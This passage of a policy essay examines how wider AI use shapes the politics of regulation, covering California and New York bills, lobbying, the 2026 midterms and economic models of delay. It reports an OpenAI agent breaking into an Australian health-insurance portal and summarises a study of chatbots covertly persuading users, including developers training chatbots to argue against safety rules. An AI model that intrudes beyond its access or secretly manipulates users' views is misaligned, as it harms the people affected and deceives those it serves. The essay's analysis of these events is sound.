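If Meta had kept Llama private, the bill would have had fewer opponents, and its critics would have found it harder to present themselves as defenders of small companies. But both houses had passed the bill comfortably despite the opposition. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, even if nobody used them for anything risky, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This argument for keeping the industry in the state doesn't depend on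 anyone relying on AI.

Earlier deployment of AI had also helped SB 1047. ChatGPT had made many lawmakers take advanced AI seriously, and the actors' union supported the bill after fighting film studios over digital copies of its members.

### Milder laws in California and New York

| Bill | Main requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, outside audits, ability to shut a model down | Vetoed, September 2024 |
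| SB 53, California | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | Safety plans, incident reports, no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe; fines up to $30 million | Legislature passed it, June 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Duties close to those of SB 53; fines up to $3 million | Signed, December 2025 |

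The laws that passed in 2025 were milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AI was in wider use by then. This seems to fit the claim that deployment weakens later safety rules, but SB 1047 failed when fewer people used AI, so these cases don't show that it would have passed earlier. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and SB 53 followed many of their recommendations. Anthropic had been guarded about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53.

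New York's bill lost its strictest provision between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. Industry lobbying probably contributed, but Governor Kathy Hochul also wanted the law to match California's SB 53. Developers were already preparing to comply with SB 53, so a similar law in New York would cost them little. California's law had the kind of increasing returns that Arthur described for technologies, because it made a similar law easier to adopt in New York and a stricter one harder to justify.

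### Attempts to override the states

Many AI companies want Congress to pre-empt these laws, or replace or block them with a federal law. Pre-emption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had briefly accepted a compromise, then rejected it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Tennessee had already passed a law against copying singers' voices with AI. Forty state attorneys general had also objected. AI products had therefore created some of the opposition that defeated the industry's proposal.

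Supporters of pre-emption failed again in December, when they tried to attach it to a defence bill. Later that month President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. The order lets the federal government threaten states with lawsuits and lost funding, but it can't repeal their laws. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia later won his state Senate race after criticising AI companies' election spending.

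By November 2026 Congress had not passed a general pre-emption law. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine pre-emption with federal rules for the most advanced models. This bargain could give the companies the single standard they want while making some of it binding.

### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one devoted to AI, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates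 had announced more than $140 million in donations (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors as an attempt to buy favourable policies. But that total includes $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First, a network that wants binding safeguards. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White says the contest between Public First and its rival network mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

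*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November, super PACs supporting stricter rules had spent $44.4 million on races, compared with $27.9 million spent by Leading the Future's side. Much of the money for the pro-regulation campaign came from a company that had grown rich by deploying AI.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may still have discouraged legislators in other states from proposing AI rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to punish lawmakers who propose them.

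Leading the Future seems to have made little effort to mobilise AI users, whereas Uber put its users at the centre of its campaigns. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement by one of Leading the Future's affiliates that praised a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. If AI companies had found that voters would defend their chatbots, the advertisements would probably mention chatbots.

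### Deaths, job fears and incidents

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued the developers, and in September 2025 parents described their children's deaths to a Senate committee.

The following month California passed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When the company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must also remind the child every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue if a company's violation harms them. New York had adopted a law on companion chatbots earlier in the year.

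This is self-undermining feedback. Parents are a large and scattered group, but a child's death gives one family a stake as large as any company's. The conversations were also stored, so lawyers could show a court exactly what the chatbot had written. Most people harmed by the lack of a safety rule find it much harder to trace the cause.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom worried that this might in practice ban children from using them, and argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. The use of chatbots therefore helped produce both bills and gave Newsom an argument against the stricter one.

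Workers have found it harder to turn their fears into law. California's governor, for example, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act. New York now asks companies that announce large layoffs whether automation was a cause, but the rule only collects information. Unions have had more success as organisers. Two unions that represent teachers and academics help fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tries to turn AI industry money into a liability for candidates.

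By the end of 2026, incidents involving AI agents had mostly led to proposals for new rules. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called this "completely unacceptable", and Australia began planning stricter rules (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). An incident like this harms many people slightly, so no group like the bereaved parents forms, but a government that has been a victim can act without waiting for anyone to organise.

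Campaigners have also linked these harms. When Demand Progress, a progressive group, launched a website tracking Leading the Future's spending, it accused AI executives of paying to block safeguards against chatbots that flirt with children, Common Dreams reports. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash that has put Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, on the same side. The opposition is therefore hard to dismiss as partisan, though people who agree that AI is a problem may want very different laws.

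### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the news site Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that industry groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few races apart from local contests and ballot measures.

Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim considers this the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts three and says it lost them all. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, all of whom lost.

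Gage cautions that most of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than AI. It backed candidates from both parties who supported safeguards, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

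In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also partly credits anxiety about AI for the Democrats' victory. This is compatible with Hashim's view, because an issue can matter to people without changing whom they vote for. A lifelong Democrat who is angry about AI would have voted for a Democrat anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

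The success rates that interest groups report are even less informative. Fairshake, the main super PAC of the cryptocurrency industry, reported backing the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The results may matter most through their effect on what politicians believe. Hashim argues that members of Congress will now fear industry money less, and that a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass early in 2027. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters have backed such safeguards, though she has her own bill to promote. President Trump could veto any law, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predict in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*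 that Democrats will divide over what to pass.

If Congress passes a strict law in 2027, it will do so when AI is far more widely used than in 2024, when California's strict bill failed. That would be strong evidence that deployment doesn't steadily reduce the chance of regulation. Waiting might still have done harm, because Congress might have passed a stricter law sooner if companies had had less money to oppose it.

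### AI companies and employees who want rules

Shareholders and employees of AI companies have some of the largest stakes in AI. Yet in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories understood the technology and had money to lose, which makes their request harder to dismiss as ignorance or self-interest, though the letter does not show what employees who didn't sign it thought.

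Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported his September call for a slowdown.

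Competition gives developers a reason to support a rule that binds all of them. Suppose two companies would each rather spend three extra months testing, but the one that waits alone will lose customers to the other. Neither will wait voluntarily, but both would accept a law requiring both to wait. The students who would pay to have everyone leave TikTok were in a similar position.

David Sacks, the investor who had advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. If an assessment costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. Unless the law exempts small developers, large companies could welcome the assessment requirement because it hurts these rivals. The waiting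 period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. A power to block training could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on how the government used it.

Even if Sacks is right about Amodei's motives, the rules could still be good for the public. Philip Morris supported FDA regulation partly because it expected its rivals to suffer more, but the law gave the FDA new powers. In both cases, the law's requirements and exemptions matter more than who asked for it.

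### Professions that AI threatens

Deployment may also create groups that press for bad rules. A doctor or lawyer who fears losing work to AI has a reason to exaggerate its dangers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries that threatened professions would use a central AI regulator to keep useful products off the market. Suppose an agency must approve a model before its release, and the model can draft a sound will for $5. Lawyers who charge $500 could press the agency to forbid the model from drafting wills, arguing that clients need protection from mistakes.

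Professions are well placed to do this. Doctors and lawyers already have associations (Olson's example is the American Medical Association), while the people who would benefit from a cheaper service are scattered, and many of them may not know the service could exist.

An Illinois law passed in August 2025 shows how hard such cases can be to judge. It forbids AI systems to provide therapy and limits licensed therapists mainly to administrative uses of AI. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported it. The law may protect vulnerable people from chatbots that give dangerous advice, but it also protects therapists from cheap competition, even where patients can't find a therapist.

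Ball instead proposes letting developers choose among private certifiers authorised by the government. No single regulator could then exclude a product from the market. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier, a risk that Ball acknowledges and tries to limit through government oversight. A developer that met its certifier's standard would be protected from some lawsuits over its users' misconduct. This protection would be a government benefit, like a veteran's pension, and certified companies would have good reason to defend it if a later government wanted to remove it.

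His worry applies mainly to rules that control what AI may be used for. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't protect lawyers or therapists from competition, so professions have little reason to try to shape it for their own benefit. The danger grows if lawmakers give the same agency authority over both AI's uses and this kind of testing.

### Persuasion through the product

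AI companies could try to influence users in a way that Uber and TikTok could not. A chatbot talks with each person individually, often about subjects they want advice on. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some Americans asked ChatGPT how to vote in the midterms. A developer might train its chatbot to criticise a proposed safety rule whenever a user mentioned it.

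Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion of this kind in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

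The difference probably depends partly on how often the policy comes up. The open conversation was about the policy from the start. Somebody who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may seldom mention economic policy, so there are few chances to persuade them covertly. A proposal for AI testing would probably come up even less often, unless it was already in the news.

These results suggest that a company would do better to ask users openly for a conversation. If the effects in the experiment carried over, open conversations with about 5% of users would change as many minds as eight weeks of covert argument with all of them, since 5% of 21 is about 1. The effects might not carry over, because people who know that an AI company has a stake in the rule may discount what its chatbot tells them.

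An open campaign would also alert the company's opponents. TikTok's message to its users gave members of Congress a fresh example of the influence they feared, and a chatbot that lobbied millions of people against its own regulation could do the same. A covert campaign would be less visible, but employees or outside researchers might expose it, and the company would have risked a scandal for an effect of about 1 point. The experiment is therefore fairly reassuring about secret persuasion, but much less so about a company that argues its case openly the week before a close vote.

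## When to regulate, and how to keep later rules possible

Lawmakers learn about AI's harms partly by watching people use it, but the industry gains customers, money and allies from the same use. In the race Callander describes, a policymaker who acts at once may choose the wrong rule, but waiting to find the right rule may make it impossible to pass.

Callander points out that a large industry isn't necessarily powerful. Its influence depends on how many votes it and its suppliers and customers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where their votes matter. The cryptocurrency industry became the largest political donor of the 2024 American elections because its companies had high valuations, so an industry can donate heavily long before most voters depend on its product.

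By these measures, AI companies have gained power unevenly. They have plenty of money, and data centres have given them suppliers in many states, but they seem to have lost public sympathy, judging by the 2026 midterms. Callander argues from theory and offers no data on how fast an industry's power grows, so the race between regulators and the industry could be closer than he fears.

### Whether to adopt AI slowly

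*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the best-known economic argument for slow adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that none is coming. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. If the technology is disastrous, the chance of seeing no disaster in the first 20 years is about 37%. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous has therefore fallen to (0.2 × 0.37)/(0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8), or about 8%. It is then reasonable to let more sectors adopt the technology, starting with those where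 it could do the least damage.

With these numbers, and assuming that half of the adopting sectors could never switch back, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because in the model a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The figures are illustrative. The 20%, for example, is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

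The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how important this assumption is. If harm becomes visible only through use, a government that delays adoption also delays learning about the harm.

In an example based on Gans's model, an AI product gives benefits worth 10 a year and has a 40% chance of also doing damage worth 30 a year. One year of full use would show whether it is harmful. Society's expected loss in that first year is 2, because 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2. In the second year, the government withdraws the product if it is harmful and keeps it if it isn't, for an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The expected total over the two years is 4, so society should adopt the product despite the expected loss in the first year.

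Suppose a laboratory could look for the harm during that year while nobody used the product. If it always found the harm, waiting would be worth 6, compared with 4 for adopting at once. If it found the harm 75% of the time, the two would be equal, and below that adopting at once would be better. A laboratory can test whether a model will write malicious code, but Gans notes that it can't easily show how people's behaviour changes once everyone has the product. For example, it can't show what happens to a school when every pupil uses AI for homework.

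All of this assumes that the government can withdraw a harmful product. If it can't, society loses 2 in both years. Gans treats the two cases separately and leaves political power out of the model. Callander adds that the chance of withdrawal falls as the industry grows. In the example, adopting immediately is better than never adopting only if the government has at least a 50% chance of being able to withdraw the product after a year.

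A partial release can be a good compromise. Suppose withdrawal is impossible, the chance of harm is 34%, and half as much use is half as likely to reveal the harm. Full adoption would lose 0.4 over the two years. Releasing the product to half of the potential users first, and to the rest only if no harm appears, would gain 1.4.

### How much delay costs

Legislators can use a similar calculation to decide when to pass a rule. Suppose they can make one attempt to pass a testing rule, either now or in three years, and they count its benefits over the next ten years. A rule passed now would be crude and worth 5 a year, or 50 in total. A rule passed in three years would be better designed and worth 10 a year for the remaining seven years, or 70 in total.

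If the early rule has a 60% chance of passing, its expected value is 0.6 × 50 = 30. The later rule is equally good if its chance of passing is 30/70, or about 43%. Legislators should therefore wait if they expect their odds to fall by less than 17 percentage points, and act now if they expect a larger fall. In general, waiting is better when

*chance of passing later* > *chance of passing now* × (*value of the early rule* / *value of the later rule*).

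The answer changes if legislators can improve an early rule. Suppose that, once it is in force, they have a 50% chance of upgrading it to the better version in year three. This adds 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 to the early rule's value, so the later rule now needs a 58% chance of passing. Waiting is worthwhile only if the odds of passing a rule hardly fall during the delay.

Irreversible harm has a similar effect. Suppose the early rule would prevent a 10% chance, over the three years, of an accident that does 200 in harm. It is then worth 70, as much as the later rule, so any fall in the odds of passing the later rule makes waiting a mistake. But if the early rule would do more harm than good, legislators should wait even if those odds fall.

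Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely. But the calculation shows that someone who fully accepts the claim about deployment can still have good reason to wait if the rule on offer today is poor and hard to amend.

### The case for gradual release

Some developers argue that releasing AI early makes good regulation more likely. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place" while "the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than people.

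OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, and its *Ten years* (2025) describes it as "one of our best decisions ever". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) argues that society has to contend with each level of capability in turn, and that this "cannot be done in a vacuum".

Events since ChatGPT's release give the argument some support. Lawmakers paid more attention to AI after using it, and California regulated companion chatbots after parents described what one had said to their child. A developer that kept its models secret until they were extremely capable would give the public no such warning. However, OpenAI earns money from each release, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

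Even when AI capability increases gradually, the number of users can grow suddenly. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual path limits how much of the economy uses a technology, but OpenAI's approach does not. In Callander's race, the number of users matters more than capability, because a company can build a constituency around a fairly modest model. A developer could first give each new model to a few thousand varied users, which would reveal many of its faults before millions of people came to rely on it.

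People also learn from exposure only about the capabilities they use. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes learns very little about whether it could help design a weapon.

After a series of harmless releases, people may even wrongly conclude that earlier precautions were mistakes, merely because the danger didn't appear. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry". But The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees. He argues that GPT-2's staged release was already a form of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts thought it sensible given what was known.

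*Planning for AGI and beyond* says the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the world should be able to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. The case for iterative deployment is strongest for harms that start small and can be undone, and much weaker for harms that are catastrophic the first time they occur.

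### The cost of acting early

In the law review article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues the opposite, that legislators usually act too soon. He traces a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then regulate it. He argues that regulators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it, and that large companies will shape whatever rules they write. Agencies then struggle to update those rules because the procedure is slow and open to legal challenge, so an early rule may fix an early design in place.

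The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives some idea of the costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects studies of its effects. One found that it reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and hurt smaller firms most. Another found that websites moved to the largest suppliers of web technology, which could best afford to comply. A third found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% compared with American firms.

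None of these studies measured how much people gained in privacy, so they can't show that the law was a mistake. Companies can see the law's costs in their accounts and lobby against them, but the privacy gains don't appear in anyone's accounts.

Even the prospect of regulation can discourage invention. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patents on medical implants fell by 35% after their suppliers faced the threat of wider legal liability. Patients who would have received those implants had no way to know what they had missed, so they could hardly complain.

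Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general laws, such as those on fraud, contracts and negligence. They apply to new technologies without a new vote, so nobody has to win Callander's race to use them. This works fairly well when a harmed person can identify who was responsible and sue, but badly when millions of people each lose a little or when the harm is too large for any company to pay for. Companies can also ask legislators for protection from lawsuits, as pesticide makers did in North Dakota and Georgia.

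His point about slow procedures matters most for timing. If agencies can't easily update a rule, they are unlikely to improve a crude early version, and the case for waiting is stronger. An early law should therefore be easy to correct, for example by letting an agency change its technical requirements without going back to the legislature.

### Barnett's ranking of obstacles

Barnett asks what might prevent governments from stopping the development of more advanced AI if they later decided to. He lists fifteen obstacles and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

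| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training methods | Society's dependence on AI | AI companies' influence |
| New approaches that need less computing power | AI chips that governments can't track | States' refusal to allow inspections |
| Creation of a catastrophically dangerous model | Chip production in many more places | Unwillingness to punish violations |
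| Release of such a model | Training spread across many small sites | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Release of AI that can survive without people | Failure to restrict research; geopolitical change | |

Dependence is plausibly harder to undo than influence, because an election can turn a legislature against an industry in a day, while an insurer needs years to train new assessors. The two also reinforce each other, since companies with more influence can encourage dependence, and a dependent public gives them a better argument against new rules. Barnett adds that lost jobs and misuse might instead lead the public to support such rules.

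He ranks technical obstacles as the worst. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. A fixed limit on training compute would then no longer cover that model, even if nobody had lobbied for a weaker rule. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies.

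The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. He therefore recommends cheap steps now that wouldn't take a product away from anybody, such as tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor what they are doing, and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

### Powers created in advance

Callander's main remedy is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. An agency that already has the power to withdraw a model can do so without a new vote. The companies would have to win a vote to take that power away, so procedures that make laws hard to pass, such as the filibuster in the US Senate, would protect the agency.

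Callander's example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. He suggests that American finance might look very different if the bureau had existed beforehand. Italy's block on ChatGPT is a more direct example. The regulator acted within months of the launch, under a privacy law already in force, and popular complaints didn't stop it.

The legislature has to say clearly which agency it is empowering and what that agency may do. Otherwise, Callander warns, companies and campaigners will look for whichever agency is friendliest to them. American cigarette companies defeated the FDA in 2000 partly because no law had clearly given it authority over them.

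Capture is still a risk. A hostile government can also disable an agency without repealing its powers, as when the Trump administration ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff to stop most of their work in 2025. Gans discusses a proposal by Hadfield and Clark that, like Ball's, relies on private bodies licensed by the government. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and companies would have to hire a private regulator to make sure they met it. This would build expertise before a crisis, but the private regulators could be captured too.

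### Thresholds and licences that expire

A legislature can also pass a rule in advance that applies only once AI reaches a certain capability. For example, it could require outside testing of any model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help. If no such model exists yet, no customer depends on one, and legislators can decide before a particular company's product is at stake.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, supports limiting how capable AI becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposed shared standards would not be binding unless governments adopted them. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of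 the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as an elaborate way of saying that there are no limits.

The main weakness of thresholds is that capabilities are hard to measure. Barnett warns that tests often miss important capabilities, so a model could cross a threshold before anyone noticed. Developers would also have reason to dispute the results, and investors might have spent billions on a model by the time it came close to the threshold. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to prove that a model is below the threshold. The rule would apply unless they could, so uncertain test results would delay the model's release.

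Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar division by industry, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Industries where AI could do little damage may adopt it freely, while the riskiest ones must wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation if companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause. The policy would also stop hospitals, for instance, from becoming dependent on AI before its risks there are clear. But companies would probably lobby to bring the date forward, just as European companies lobbied to postpone the AI Act.

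Normally a product stays on sale unless legislators pass a rule against it. If its licence expires after three years, the developer has to justify renewing it, and opponents don't need to assemble a majority to stop the product.

The EU already approves pesticides for limited periods. In 2017 it renewed glyphosate for only five years, after the European Commission had first proposed fifteen. In 2023 member states could not agree on whether to renew it, and the Commission approved it for ten more years. Expiry forced a review each time, but by then so many farmers relied on glyphosate that refusal would have been very disruptive. A short licence would therefore be more useful when a product is new than after many people have come to rely on it. Frequent renewals also cost money, which large developers can afford more easily than small ones.

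### Grandfathering and compensation

Grandfathering reduces resistance by exempting the people who would lose most. New York left existing ride-hailing cars on the road when it stopped licensing new ones, so the drivers of those cars had reason to support the freeze. The method suits products that wear out or harms that grow with each new user. It is a poor choice if an existing system is dangerous, because that system stays in use.

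If a law will exempt every AI system in use on 1 January, companies may rush to install as many as they can in December. Legislators can prevent this by exempting only systems already in use when they announced the proposal. They can also end the exemption after a few years, although exempt companies will then have a reason to campaign for an extension.

A government can leave a rule intact and compensate people for accepting it, as the American government did when it bought out tobacco quotas. It can easily underestimate how much compensation is needed. In the example from Coate and Morris's model, a firm that has already switched to a protected business would pay the policymaker up to 7 to keep the protection, and the policymaker would accept 2.5. Covering the firm's cost of 3 to switch back lowers the most it would pay to 4, which is still enough to keep the protection. The compensation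 has to exceed 4.5 before the firm will no longer pay the policymaker enough. Ending the policy would bring society an overall gain of 5, so the compensation may still be worthwhile for the public.

The cost of compensation would rise as use spread, as it did with American pesticides, which might make a government hesitate to withdraw a product at all. A promise of full compensation might also encourage companies to depend on dangerous systems, because the public would cover their losses. A fund paid for by AI developers would avoid some of these problems, particularly if it covered hospitals and small businesses but not companies that had ignored published warnings.

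### Dividing the industry

Callander also suggests keeping the sources of political power in separate companies. Suppose one company trains models and has most of the money, while other companies build products with them and have most of the jobs and public sympathy. A rule on training would fall on a rich company with few employees. If one company owned everything, it could present the rule as a threat to thousands of workers and popular products. Legislators could prevent this by limiting how many product businesses a model developer may own.

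Callander hopes that divided companies would also lobby against each other and so reveal what they know about the technology. There is some reason to doubt this, because he and Li found that competition makes it harder for a policymaker to learn what companies know about possible harms.

Separate companies can still form an alliance. The start-ups that opposed California's SB 1047 didn't belong to Meta, but they used its free models and feared losing them. Competition and different views about regulation have already divided AI developers to some extent without any law to break them up, as the rival political networks in the 2026 elections showed. Forced separation might also make products worse or more expensive. It is probably the slowest and least certain of the remedies.

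### Sequencing

Climate policy is the best-developed example of sequencing, in which early policies create support for stricter ones. Dodyk (2024), in *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition*, notes that governments usually begin with subsidies and detailed regulations, although economists think a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply. He uses a model to suggest why this order can make sense.

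Suppose a country has 100 electoral districts, and 60 of them depend on polluting industries. Their representatives would vote down a carbon tax. The government instead offers a subsidy for clean technology, with a low carbon tax or none. If 11 of the 60 districts take the subsidy and invest, 51 districts would then gain from a carbon tax, and it passes. The subsidy wastes some money, but it creates a majority for the tax.

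Germany's history fits this pattern. From the 1990s it paid generous prices for renewable electricity, which created companies and workers with a stake in clean energy. It later replaced the fixed payments with auctions, and in 2021 it introduced a carbon price for heating and transport. Canada also moved from subsidies and regulations to a national carbon price in 2018, but in 2025 it dropped the part that consumers paid, so a sequence like this can also be reversed.

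In Dodyk's model, sequencing fails to start if clean technology isn't good enough to make the subsidy affordable, because the districts that are already clean won't pay for it. It may also fail if the government cares too much about the climate. Polluting districts then expect a high tax later, so more of them claim the subsidy and it costs too much. A risk that the government will lose the next election can sometimes help, because fewer districts then invest and the subsidy costs less.

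For AI, governments might begin by paying for safety tests and secure ways to run AI agents. Testing companies would then want a law that made testing compulsory. An insurer that had already secured its agents might want its rivals to bear the same cost. Governments could also help companies keep some staff who can work without AI, which would make it less damaging to withdraw AI later, even if it created no new supporters of regulation.

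An early policy may fail to lead to a stricter one. California's SB 53 helped New York pass a similar law, but not a stricter one. Testing companies might also defend tests that earn them money but find nothing. An early policy is more likely to lead to a stricter rule if it creates a group that would gain from the stricter rule itself.

### Which rules threaten users least

The remedies are easier to choose once it is clear who would resist a particular rule.

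| Safety rule | What present users would lose | Who has most reason to resist | Most suitable remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Almost nothing | Developers | A clear duty, passed early |
| Limit on training | Better models in future | Developers and investors in data centres | Thresholds set early, sequencing |
| Test before release | Time, while new models wait | Developers | An agency created in advance, sequencing |
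| Limit on behaviour | The forbidden function | People who use that function | Temporary grandfathering |
| Withdrawal | The whole system | Organisations that rely on it | Powers created in advance, compensation |

Disclosure rules threaten users least, but they don't stop developers from doing anything dangerous. Among the rules that do, limits on new training take the least from current users, because every existing model can keep running. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks. The delay took no existing model away from customers, though it was voluntary and much milder than the limits Anthropic's chief executive wants from governments.

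Users would still be worse off if a limit on training also prevented repairs. For example, a developer may need to train a model further to close a security hole. Barnett's plan would allow small training runs and runs for narrow, safe purposes, which should leave room for most repairs.

Each new data centre gives the developers and investors who build it more to lose from a limit on training. A government that may want such a limit therefore has good reason to set the threshold early, even if the threshold is well above any existing model. For withdrawing a model already in use, the government has more to gain from making sure that an agency has the power to order the withdrawal, and that hospitals and other essential services can manage without the model for a while.
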